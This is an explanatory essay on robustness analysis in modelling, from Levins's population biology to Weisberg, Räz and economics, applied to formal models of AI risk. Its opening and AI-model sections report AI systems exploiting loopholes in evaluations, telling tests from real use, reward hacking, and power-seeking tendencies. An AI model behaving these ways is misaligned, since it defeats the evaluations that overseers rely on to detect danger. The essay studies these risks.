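# Robustness analysis and the independence requirement for AI risk models

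## What is robustness analysis, and which models of AI risk could it apply to?

Robustness analysis means checking whether several simplified models, each false in its own way, produce the same result, and trusting the result more if they do. The biologist Richard Levins set out the idea in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) for a field whose subject was too complicated for any one model, and philosophers of science have argued about it since. Economists, climate scientists and people who study the risks of advanced AI also face subjects too complicated for a single model.

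Researchers cannot yet observe an advanced AI system fully, and the systems that worry them most may not exist yet. Testing also has limits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI, and found none whose results they could confidently apply to real deployment. Their review stops at systems from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, but they also suspect that no responsible experiment could meet that standard for the most dangerous behaviours.

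Part of the case for risk therefore rests on theory, and much of the theory consists of simplified models, several of which support similar conclusions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites three formal results on power-seeking. It concludes that power-seeking is already "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, though it adds a caution about reasoning from ideal agents to trained ones. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli are authors of two of the three results, and the third extends the same line of analysis. How much the agreement between the results strengthens the case for risk depends on what the models have in common.

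### Models and their assumptions

A model here is a simplified mathematical or simulated description that people use to reason about a real system, called the model's target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the shape of the real car but none of its materials. For AI risk, the target is an advanced AI system together with its surroundings.

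An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the target. For example, a modeller might treat an ice rink as frictionless, although real ice has a little friction. Leaving something out is a milder step because it doesn't require a false assumption. A modeller can ignore what the planets are made of without assuming anything false about them, but treating them as perfect spheres is an idealisation.

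Assumptions also differ in their role. The core assumption is the causal claim the modeller wants to learn about. Auxiliary assumptions are whatever else the derivation needs, and modellers often choose them to make the mathematics workable. In a model of a puck sliding over ice, Newton's law of motion belongs to the core, and zero friction is an auxiliary. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* gives the current definition, under which a result is derivationally robust if modellers can derive it from several models that share a core but vary in their auxiliaries. This gives them a robust theorem, a conditional claim that, other things equal, the result follows if the core assumption holds. The theorem does not establish that the core assumption holds of the target.

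Physicists seldom need robustness analysis. Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis* that they have well-tested general theories, from which they can estimate how much each idealisation distorts a result. For example, they can calculate the effect of ignoring friction. Population biologists have no such theory, so they compare models with one another instead. AI researchers are in much the same position, because they have no accepted theory for estimating how far a trained system will depart from the ideal agent of a theorem.

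### Why Levins wanted several models

When Levins was writing, population genetics and ecology relied on incompatible simplifications. Population geneticists tracked genes but ignored the ages and density of the population, and usually assumed a constant environment. Ecologists let the environment vary and studied many species together, but treated the members of each species as genetically identical. Real populations evolve and fluctuate at the same time. Levins guessed that a "brute force" model, which would represent everything faithfully, would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags.

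Levins gave three reasons why it would be useless. There are too many quantities to measure, and some would each take a lifetime. The equations have no analytical solution and exceeded the capacity of good computers. Even if somebody solved them, the answer would be ratios and sums of products of parameters that would have no meaning for a human reader. Faster computers have eased the second problem but not the third. Walmsley, in *The strategy of model building in climate science*, argues that Levins's challenges still apply to state-of-the-art climate models, which need data that nobody can obtain.

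So modellers must simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered for one stock over a short period and got exact, testable predictions. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism, writing general equations with precise solutions and hoping that the unrealistic assumptions would cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends a certain way, and they predicted comparisons, such as the direction in which tropical species will differ from temperate ones.

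Philosophers have since disputed whether this trade-off is strict. Either way, there is a case for comparing models, because even the most flexible model contains artificial assumptions that may produce its results. Levins compared the danger to reading a map. Map readers know that neighbouring places on the map are neighbours on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that the paper fibres visible under a microscope are not roads. It is much harder to tell which features of a mathematical model are artificial. His remedy, which he summarised as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models give similar results, the shared result depends little on the details of any one of them.

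Taylor (2000), in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, who were told to look for the truth where the papers' separate lies overlapped. He also thinks "robustness" is an unfortunate word because it suggests a solidity that Levins never claimed. Levins regarded every result as provisional and thought modellers had a duty to keep looking for circumstances that would overturn it.

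### A result that survived three models

Levins's main example is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend toward polymorphism. A niche is the range of conditions in which a species does well. Polymorphism is the presence of two or more distinct types in one population.

Levins's first model has two environments. Each type of organism does best under certain conditions, and its fitness, roughly its rate of multiplication, falls as conditions move away from them. Levins gives every type's fitness curve the same shape and varies only where it peaks, although he knows that real curves also differ in height and steepness. He plots each type as a point whose coordinates are its fitness in the first environment, W₁, and in the second, W₂. A population that mixes two types lies on the straight line between their points. If the environments are similar,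 an intermediate type copes with both, and mixing gains nothing. If they are very different, the intermediate type does badly in both, and a mixture can reach combinations of W₁ and W₂ that no single type can.

The outcome then depends on how organisms experience the variation. If the two environments occur in small patches, each individual samples both, and the population grows at the average rate pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂, where p is the share of the first environment. If the environment changes from one generation to the next, the growth rates multiply across generations, and the population grows at the rate W₁^p × W₂^(1−p).

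Suppose, for example, that two specialists each have fitness 1 in their own environment and 0.2 in the other, and that the first environment makes up 60 per cent of the total. A half-and-half mixture has fitness 0.6 in either environment. In small patches, the first specialist has an average fitness of 0.68 and beats the mixture. When the environment changes over time, its average falls to about 0.53 because fitness multiplies across generations, which gives bad generations more weight. The mixture stays at 0.6 and wins.

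The second model lets conditions vary continuously and drops the fixed shape of the fitness curve. A species has a fixed budget of fitness, C, to spread over all conditions s, so that ∫W(s)ds = C, where W(s) is its fitness in condition s. For variation in space, Levins maximises ∫W(s)P(s)ds, where P(s) is the frequency of each condition, and the best plan puts the whole budget on the most common condition. For variation in time, he maximises ∫log W(s)P(s)ds, and the best plan spreads the budget in proportion to each condition's frequency, so W(s) = C·P(s). The more variable the environment, the flatter the curve and the broader the niche. Polymorphism follows if conditions range more widely than any single type can cover.

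The first model has two separate environments, and a type's fitness in one limits its fitness in the other through the shape of the curve. The second has a continuum of environments, and fitness allocated to one condition contributes nothing in any other. Levins counted the agreement of such different models as support for the theorem, but he also noted that both work out the best possible population and ignore genetics. Evolution need not reach that population, and Levins thought it was not obvious that it would even move toward it.

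That is why he adds a third model, with one gene in two variants. Inheritance now restricts which populations can exist, since parents that carry both variants have offspring of all three genetic combinations. Levins uses Ronald Fisher's finding that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves gene frequencies toward the highest average log fitness, so he no longer just assumes that the optimum matters. When each individual lives in one environment or the other, enough variation again broadens the niche. In a finely mixed environment, however, polymorphism requires organisms with both variants to do better on average, a condition unrelated to hedging against uncertainty.

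In all three models, uncertainty enters through a product of fitnesses or, equivalently, a sum of logarithms, and their agreement depends largely on this shared assumption. The assumption seems to be part of the core, since growth over successive generations really is multiplicative. If Levins had chosen it only for convenience, the agreement would be much weaker evidence.

The theorem also has limitations. It predicts the direction of an effect but not its size, and its central term, "uncertainty", does not distinguish between changing conditions, patchy habitat and low productivity.

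### A result that one new term reversed

Levins sets beside this the proposition that a high intrinsic rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. He reports that it follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

in which x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the level that the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh had found that the result also holds in a system of many predator and prey species with no K in it. That makes two models with different assumptions and the same result.

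Levins is not satisfied, because he can see that the models agree due to a property they share. In both, a high r speeds the recovery of a small population and the crash of one that has grown too large. Nobody intended the second effect when defining r, and whether real populations show it depends on how they use their resources. Levins then observes that adding a single term, −px, for deaths from an outside predator at rate p, can reverse the result even in the simple logistic. Setting growth to zero gives a steady population of K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, increasing r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins calls the theorem fragile and declines to assert it as a biological fact.

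### Measurements, senses and derivations

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, treats Levins's method as one case of a much broader practice. Scientists reach a result by several independent routes, look for what stays the same across them, work out how far that agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain the cases where it fails. The routes can be models, experiments, instruments or senses. For example, people trust that a table is there because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool sight and touch in the same way.

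Measurement is the clearest case. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one go wrong for different reasons, so if both show 20 degrees, a fault in either is unlikely to explain the match. If their readings differ when they are measuring the same thing, we can learn something about the instruments from the difference.

Wimsatt supports this with arithmetic. Suppose each step of an argument has the same small, independent chance of error, p₀. A derivation of m steps then succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)^m, which is about 35 per cent for ten steps with a 10 per cent risk each. If there are instead m independent routes to the same conclusion, each with probability p₀ of failing, they all fail with probability p₀^m, which is one in a thousand for three routes with a 10 per cent risk each.

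The second sum holds only if the routes fail independently. Wimsatt asks for "at least partial independence" and says the method fails most strikingly when investigators find agreement among tests or models they assume are independent, but have in fact repeated one error. He cites a criticism of IQ scales on these grounds, and his longest example is a set of biological models of group selection. The arithmetic also fits slips in reasoning better than idealisations, which the modeller already knows are false. Critics have asked whether agreement among false models can prove anything.

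### The AI models

In machine learning, "robustness" usually means something else. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define it as the relative stability of one thing, such as a system's performance, when something else changes, such as its inputs. For example, a coloured patch placed in a scene can disable the motion-sensing part of a self-driving car's vision, and engineers would say that the vision system lacks robustness. They test one system on varied data, whereas robustness analysis compares several models of a target to find what they have in common. A theorem about AI could therefore be robust in the second sense even if every system it describes were easy to fool.

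Three groups of AI risk models look like candidates for such a comparison. The first concerns power-seeking, an agent's tendency to gain or keep resources and options because they help with many goals. For example, a school-leaver who doesn't know what career she wants may still save money and avoid closing off subjects. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea its first formal theory, using a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

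Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or judge a system while failing to do what its designers want. The measure is a countable proxy for that goal. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on difficult customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI systems that find such loopholes in evaluations as a leading concern among AI developers.

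In goal misgeneralisation, a system that behaved as intended in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Suppose a delivery driver learned his round when the depot stood beside a church, but he learned to head for the steeple rather than the depot. Nobody would notice until the depot moved and he drove skilfully to the wrong place. This can happen even if the measure used in training was correct, because heading for either one would have scored the same while they stood together.

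Levins's method needs a target that is hard to measure and models that simplify it heavily, and each group has both. Nobody appears to have published a robustness analysis that covers all three groups. Where the following sections apply the method to these models without citing a source for the comparison, the argument is new and has not been scrutinized as Levins's examples have.

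## Can agreement among models that are all false support a claim about the world?

The best-known objection to Levins's method came from the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), they treated a robust theorem as a statement, R, that follows logically from every model in a set, and asked when this would show that R is true.

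They considered three cases. If we know that at least one of the models is true, R must be true, because a true model cannot imply a false result. Similarly, a passenger who knows that her train will take one of three routes, each lasting at least two hours, can be sure that her journey will take at least two hours. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement doesn't guarantee R, because false assumptions can lead to false conclusions. The passenger can't work out how long her journey will take from three routes that the train won't take. If we don't know whether any of the models is true, their agreement doesn't guarantee R either.

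Weisberg adds that modellers would not need robustness analysis if they knew their models were true. They use it because every model they have contains idealisations, but that is the case in which it seems to fail.

*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) reports Orzack and Sober as arguing that agreement among false models does not make R true, while Weisberg reads them as holding that it provides no evidence about R at all. The three cases support only the first, weaker claim, because evidence can be good without guaranteeing a conclusion. If the passenger thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her train will take one of the three routes, she should think a journey of two hours or more at least 70 per cent likely. But when every model contains an idealisation, the chance that one of them is exactly true is zero, so this reasoning no longer sets a minimum probability for R, and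 a modeller needs some other reason to trust the shared result.

Orzack and Sober also accused Levins of inventing a kind of confirmation that requires no observation, since his modeller compares models with one another and never looks at data. Because he refused to assert a fragile theorem as a biological fact, they inferred that he must count robustness itself as evidence of truth. That inference is somewhat hasty, because someone can refuse to assert fragile results without asserting every robust one. But Levins had written of "our truth", so their reading was somewhat understandable. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks that their real worry was whether the models are independent, and that neither Levins nor Weisberg properly answered it.

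### Levins's reply

Levins objects to sorting models into true and false. A useful model resembles its target in some ways and differs from it in others, so part of it may be true while the rest is false or holds only in some cases. The modeller has to find out what follows from the true part.

He writes C for the core that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary. Each model consists of C and one of the Vs. If R follows from C with V₁, from C with V₂, and so on, then

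C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) ⇒ R.

If the Vs cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so the bracket is always true and can drop out, leaving C ⇒ R. For example, if R follows from C both when the prey can hide from predators and when they can't, then R follows from C alone.

This position is closer to Orzack and Sober's than the tone of the exchange suggests. If C is true of the target and the Vs cover every alternative, one of the models is true, and Orzack and Sober agree that R must then be true. Levins adds a way to reach that conclusion without knowing which model is true.

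Modellers rarely cover every alternative. When they don't, Levins claims only that they can be more confident that C implies R as they cover more alternatives. If the range seems wide enough, they may say that C "usually" implies R, which he admits is not a very exciting theorem but may be good biology.

If a result holds in ten variants of a model, that is weak evidence that it holds in most of the thousands nobody has tried, especially if modellers chose the ten because their equations were easy to solve. Some auxiliary assumptions, such as an infinitely large population, are false of every real system. If a modeller replaces one of these with another that is equally false, the set of variants still does not include the real case. Levins's argument works better when each variant is true somewhere, as when predators hunt alone in one place and in packs in another.

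Levins denies that any of this bypasses observation. Modellers rely on observation to choose the core and the plausible variants, and to test the predictions. His formula also doesn't imply that C is true. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, treats the method as an argument for the truth of the shared assumption, and objects with an imaginary survey from the 16th century. One person believes that the Sun goes round the Earth because the Church teaches it, another because he finds Copernicus unconvincing, and a third because he has read Ptolemy. All three agree and are wrong. The example is a good reason not to infer the core from the agreement, but Levins leaves C as a condition that needs its own support. The shared assumption and the conclusion in Hudson's example are also the same belief, so nobody has derived a result from a core.

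### The Volterra principle

Weisberg's defence of robustness analysis starts from a worked example. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and fishery statistics showed predatory fish gaining on their prey. When fishing recovered after the war, the balance shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model that Alfred Lotka had also analysed independently. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

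dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, and m is the death rate of the predators. The rate at which predators catch prey depends on a, and b is the number of new predators produced per prey caught.

In this model the two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. Their averages over a cycle equal the values at which neither population would change, so we can find them by setting both equations to zero. The second equation gives V = m/(ab), which is just enough prey for predator births to replace predator deaths. The first gives P = r/a, which is just enough predators to eat all the growth in prey. The ratio of average predators to average prey is therefore

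(r/a) ÷ (m/(ab)) = rb/m.

A general pesticide kills both species. It lowers r and raises m, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall. Suppose r is 0.5, m is 0.25, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. There are then 50 predators and 250 prey on average, a ratio of 0.2. If the pesticide lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.35, the averages become 40 predators and 350 prey, and the ratio drops to about 0.11. The number of prey rises even though the pesticide kills them. This effect is called the Volterra principle. Fishing also kills both species, so the model predicts that a wartime break in fishing will favour the predators.

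The model is unrealistic in many ways. For instance, the prey would multiply without limit if the predators disappeared. Weisberg therefore repeats the analysis with limited growth, replacing rV in the first equation with the logistic term r(1 − V/K)V, where K is again the level that the environment can support. The prey still average m/(ab), but the predators now average (r/a)(1 − m/(abK)), and the ratio becomes

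r(abK − m)/(aKm).

If K is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the pesticide changes the averages from 37.5 predators and 250 prey to 26 predators and 350 prey. The ratio of predators to prey falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. The endless cycles disappear once growth has a limit, so they depended on the idealisation of unlimited growth, but the pesticide still lowers the ratio. Weisberg finds the same effect in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

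### Weisberg's four steps

Comparing models in this way is the first of four steps in Weisberg's account. The second is to look for a structure that the models share and that produces the result. In these models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The modeller can now state the robust theorem that, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators in any system with this structure. The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a claim about real animals, and the fourth is to look for conditions that would make the claim fail.

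The comparison needs varied models, but Weisberg's three are closely related. The limited-growth model becomes Volterra's if K is infinite, and the model with limited appetites becomes the limited-growth model if appetites have no limit. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, widened the range with two simulations that follow individual animals. They distinguished robustness to changes in a model's numbers, causal structure and mathematical framework, and found that the principle has all three.

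The structure that models share can also be so close to the result that the theorem is almost true by definition. If the prey's growth rate controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate controls the number of prey, then lowering the first rate and raising the second could hardly fail to increase prey relative to predators. Weisberg and Reisman's later version has more content. It requires only that predators and prey be "negatively coupled", meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey, and more prey to more predators. An ecologist could check this condition without spraying pesticide, but the later version turned out to be false.

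Weisberg's third example, in which predators have limited appetites, is less secure than the other two. The calculations concern the equilibrium, the point at which neither population changes. In Volterra's model, the average population sizes equal this equilibrium, and when growth is limited, the populations settle down to it. When predators' appetites are limited, the populations can keep cycling around the equilibrium, and Weisberg doesn't prove that their average moves with it.

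### One proof instead of several models

The philosopher Tim Räz found both the error in the later version and a way to do without the survey of models. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, uses a more general pair of equations:

dV/dt = r f(V)V − p(V)P

dP/dt = p(V)P − mP.

The function f describes how the growth of the prey depends on their number, and p describes how many prey each predator catches. For simplicity, each prey caught produces one new predator. Räz assumes that as prey become more numerous, f never rises and p always rises, and that the two populations can balance, but he doesn't choose formulas for f and p.

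When neither population is changing, the second equation gives p(V) = m. The first then gives a ratio of predators to prey of

P/V = r f(V)/m.

A pesticide raises m. Since p(V) must equal m, and p rises with V, there must be more prey. This lowers f(V) or leaves it unchanged, and the pesticide also lowers r. The top of the fraction therefore falls and the bottom rises, so the ratio must fall.

All three of Weisberg's models are special cases of this one, and the proof explains why they agree. Räz concludes that they were never independent. In Levins's terms, he has covered every admissible version of f and p at once, so the result doesn't depend on confidence about untried variants of this kind.

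We can also use the proof to find where the principle fails. Suppose that prey breed better in large groups, so that f rises over some range. In the first numerical example, the pesticide raised the prey from 250 to 350 and reduced the predators from 50 to 40. If each prey animal's contribution to growth is 1.8 times as high at 350 as at 250, there will be 72 predators instead of 40, and the ratio of predators to prey will rise from 0.2 to 0.206. The system is still negatively coupled, because predators eat prey and benefit from them, but the pesticide has increased the number of predators.

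Räz holds that exceptions can occur even where the populations are stable, but his own condition for stability restricts them. It implies that f(V)/p(V) is falling at the balance point, so a small dose of pesticide, which increases the prey only slightly, must lower the ratio. An exception can occur only if the dose is large enough to move the prey population through a range in which f rises steeply.

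A single theorem cannot always replace a survey of models. Räz recommends looking for such a theorem when the models use the same kind of mathematics, yield exactly the same result and reach it by similar derivations. His proof does not cover Weisberg and Reisman's simulations or models in which predators get in one another's way.

If nobody can find a general model, the agreement may be a coincidence, like the fact that the thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9. Räz points out that two models might then each drop a different idealisation and still give the result, although no model that drops both gives it. Similarly, a twin-engined plane can fly with either engine off but not with both off. A modeller who removes idealisations one at a time can therefore miss that the result needs at least one of them.

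### What the comparison confirms

Weisberg defends robustness analysis but accepts part of Orzack and Sober's case against it. Comparing models and finding their shared structure is mathematics, and he agrees that mathematics alone cannot confirm a claim about animals. In his view, robustness analysis identifies robust theorems but does not confirm them.

Their support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a mathematical framework can represent a certain kind of thing. Suppose a biologist watches a population for 20 generations and finds that its growth fits the logistic equation. The biologist can fairly safely say that the equation will keep predicting the population's size if it keeps growing logistically, because biologists have ample evidence that the equation can describe such growth. Predicting that the growth will continue to fit is much riskier.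 Similarly, ecologists' experience with differential equations gives them reason to treat a mathematical link between structure and result as a causal one.

This answers the charge of confirmation without observation, since observations support the framework, but it doesn't give robust theorems any special support. Ecologists have the same grounds for believing that if a population fits Volterra's original equations exactly, it will cycle for ever. That conditional is of little use because no real population fits them exactly. Robustness analysis helps by weakening the condition. Once modellers know that the effect of a pesticide doesn't depend on unlimited growth, they can expect it in more systems. The effect becomes more probable in a given system only to the extent that the system is more likely to meet the weaker condition.

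A conditional with an unrealistic "if" can still help test a claim about the world. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, gives an example from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who studied neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm. In a population of N organisms, each with two copies of a gene, 2Nu new neutral mutations appear per generation, where u is the mutation rate per copy. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually replacing every other version of the gene. Multiplying these two quantities cancels N, so neutral mutations take over at the rate u regardless of population size.

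The derivation assumes perfect neutrality and treats changes at different places in the gene as independent, which is almost never strictly true, but biologists use the result as a baseline. In 1991, McDonald and Kreitman compared a gene in three closely related species of fruit fly. If all the mutations were neutral, the ratio of protein-changing to silent differences should be the same between the species as within them. They found more protein-changing differences between the species than neutrality predicts, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of them.

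Sober told Plutynski that such uses help scientists discover hypotheses, not justify them. She replies that scientists often use one derivation for both, and the fruit fly case supports her. But the model helped justify a conclusion in that case only because McDonald and Kreitman compared its prediction with real genes.

Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober revived the objection in a new form in 2025, arguing that defenders of robustness try to learn from tautologies. If a result follows from a set of assumptions, it always did, and a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. They learn something when they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, and they can reasonably become more confident that the core leads to the result. Lehtinen concedes that this confirmation is not empirical.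 Existing data support the result no more directly than before, although robustness may strengthen indirect links to evidence.

### From the conditional to a real system

Weisberg thinks that anyone applying a robust theorem to a real system must first work out how often the core structure occurs in systems of that kind, and how equal other things have to be for that structure to produce the result.

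Modellers can answer much of the second question by changing their models and seeing what breaks the result, as Räz did. But they can only test for disturbances they have thought of, and they still need to know which ones are present in the real system.

The first question depends more on observation. Weisberg suggests that models can help here too, because if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain a structure, the phenomenon itself very probably has it. This is the weakest part of his account, because the structure is in the models because modellers put it there. If they had good evidence for doing so, that evidence supports the claim, and building more models with the same structure adds no further support.

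The theorem alone does not establish that the Volterra principle explains the wartime change in the Adriatic fisheries. One would also have to show that the species were related as the models assume, that fishing killed both predators and prey, and that nothing else outweighed its effect. The statistics would also have to be sound, and Egon Pearson was already disputing them in 1927.

The theorems about power-seeking in AI have the same form. They give reason to expect a system to keep its options open if it chooses in the way they assume. Finding out whether trained AI systems choose that way requires evidence about those systems, which further proofs from the same assumption cannot provide.

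## Do the models have to be probabilistically independent?

Many people trust a result that several models share because it would be a strange coincidence if different models all gave the same wrong answer. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, compares this reasoning with a case in which it clearly works. She imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, all of which show 300 pounds, far more than she expected. Any one of them could be faulty, but they are unlikely to share a fault, and it would be very odd for different faults to produce the same number. The agreement is unsurprising if she really does weigh 300 pounds, because her weight affects every scale's reading.

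A model has no such connection to the fact it is meant to help modellers learn. When an ecologist derives the Volterra principle from a pair of equations, the result follows from the assumptions, and it would still follow if real fish behaved differently. The truth of the result therefore can't explain why the models agree in the way that Harris's weight explains why the readings agree. Even if the result is true, it is still surprising that different false assumptions lead to it.

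Harris allows that it may be possible to explain the agreement in a particular case by showing that every model represents the target well enough for the purpose, despite its false assumptions. A purely mathematical explanation isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the models relate to the target. For example, Räz's proof explains why Weisberg's three predator models agree, but it would be valid even if there were no predators.

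The world does influence models in one way, because modellers usually know the facts they want to explain. Volterra, for example, wanted to explain the fishery statistics. If several modellers adjust their assumptions until their models reproduce the same known fact, the models will agree on that fact, but this is weak evidence that any of the modellers has found the right cause.

### Four meanings of "independent"

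Levins wrote of "independent lies" without explaining what makes lies independent, and his critics and defenders have used "independent" in at least four senses.

Two models are logically independent if neither implies that the other is true or false. Orzack and Sober considered and rejected this meaning of independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (2015), repeats their example of one model in which animals mate at random and another in which they don't. If either model is true, the other is false, so they are not logically independent. But Levins wanted modellers to replace one simplification with another, and the two will often contradict each other.

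Models are independent in their assumptions if they share no false assumptions outside the core, which the modeller hopes is true. This kind of independence comes in degrees. Modellers can check for it by going through the models line by line, but they can easily miss an assumption that everybody in their field makes.

Two results are probabilistically independent, given a hypothesis, if someone who already knows whether the hypothesis is true should not change what they expect of one result after learning the other.

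Models can also be independent in origin, if people with different training built them for different purposes. The two power-seeking results by Turner and Tadepalli are not independent in origin, but they might still depend on different assumptions. And two strangers might make the same false assumption because they learned it from the same textbook. The only way to find out whether two results share an assumption is to read their proofs.

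### Convenient falsehoods in economics

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) tries to show that models with a common core can still be independent in a useful way. Harris considers it the best available defence of the argument from coincidence.

They divide auxiliary assumptions into two kinds. A Galilean assumption removes a known or suspected cause so that the modeller can study another cause alone, as when a physicist ignores friction. Modellers make a tractability assumption only because the mathematics would be too hard without it.

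Their main example is the economist Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman starts with two identical regions that have farm workers, who cannot move, and factory workers, who can. Firms want to be near their customers, and factory workers want to live where firms offer more goods at lower cost, so industry tends to gather in one place. Competition in the crowded region and the need to supply farm workers elsewhere tend to spread it out. In the model, industry gathers in one region when large-scale production is much cheaper per unit than small-scale production, firms have strong market power and goods are cheap to transport.

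To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg, which nobody believes. In 2002, Ottaviano and colleagues replaced this assumption with a transport cost that rises linearly with distance, and also changed the formula for what consumers want. The main conclusions still held. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this as a reason to think the result depends on the true assumption that goods are costly to move, rather than on the melting.

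Kuorikoski and colleagues treat a failure differently if it involves a Galilean assumption. For example, Krugman's model left out the cost of transporting farm goods. When later modellers added it, industry could stay spread out even though factory goods were cheap to transport. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as the discovery of another force that spreads industry out, not as a defeat for the original theorem. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) likewise point out that modellers sometimes learn at least as much from a fragile result as from a robust one.

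This distinction is useful, but it lets anyone defending a theorem excuse an awkward failure by calling it a discovery. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that modellers sometimes move an assumption from one kind to the other, and can be wrong to do so. Harris adds that one formula for transport costs or for predators' catches may be closer to the truth than another, in which case the choice between them isn't only a matter of convenience.

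### The condition

The models share core assumptions by design, so Kuorikoski and colleagues require only the tractability assumptions to be independent. But a result either follows from a set of assumptions or doesn't, so chance plays no part in whether it follows. They therefore define independence by what a modeller believes before doing the derivation. She should have no positive reason to think that if one false tractability assumption leads to a certain kind of error, another will too.

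Let H be the hypothesis that the result is true of the target. R₁ means that the first model yields the result, R₂ means that the second does, and Pr(R₁ | H) is the probability of R₁ if H is true. The condition is then

Pr(R₁ and R₂ | H) = Pr(R₁ | H) × Pr(R₂ | H)

Pr(R₁ and R₂ | not-H) = Pr(R₁ | not-H) × Pr(R₂ | not-H).

Evidence that meets this condition can add up quickly. Suppose Harris initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she weighs 300 pounds. If she does, each scale has a 90 per cent chance of showing 300, and if she doesn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. When one scale shows 300, the probability that she weighs 300 pounds rises to about 48 per cent. When a second scale also shows 300, it rises to about 99 per cent.

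The definition refers to what the modeller believes, so ignorance makes independence easier to achieve. If nobody in a field has noticed a bias that two models share, nobody has a reason to expect it to affect both in the same way, and the models count as independent. Kuorikoski and colleagues themselves mention Wimsatt's example of the group-selection models, which all implied that group selection has no causal effect because they shared a hidden bias. Biologists who hadn't noticed the bias would have judged the models independent by the 2010 definition. We seem to need a definition that also depends on what is in the models.

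### Unreliable instruments

Kuorikoski and colleagues cite *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, to show that independent agreement should increase confidence. According to Harris, the book proves that positive results from several instruments should raise the probability of a hypothesis if they meet the condition above and certain others. Bovens and Hartmann's earlier paper, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compares several ways of gaining support from instruments that are not fully reliable, such as repeating a measurement or calibrating the instrument.

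Another condition is that unreliable instruments must err at random, with some fixed chance of giving a positive report whatever the truth is, like a broken thermometer that displays random numbers. Bovens and Hartmann explicitly exclude instruments that accurately measure the wrong thing. Five thermometers hung on a hot wall to measure air temperature may agree closely because they are all measuring the wall.

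Harris objects that Kuorikoski and colleagues never show that unreliable models err at random. There is good reason to doubt that the errors are random. A false assumption has the same effect every time anyone repeats the derivation, and it can push two models that share it toward the same wrong result.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats unreliable sources as systematically biased and allows for degrees of independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that on both his account and Bovens and Hartmann's, an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Both accounts therefore fit models poorly, because a model with a true core and some false auxiliary assumptions may be informative about some things and misleading about others.

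Lehtinen also notes that using one instrument repeatedly can reveal how reliable it is, whereas a modeller who derives the same result again from the same assumptions learns nothing new. Several different instruments therefore do not always provide more support than one instrument used repeatedly.

Fitelson's result in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) applies beyond instruments. He calls two pieces of evidence independent regarding a hypothesis H if knowing one doesn't change how much the other supports H. Harris reports that if two such pieces of evidence each support H, they support it more together than either does alone, on several popular measures of support.

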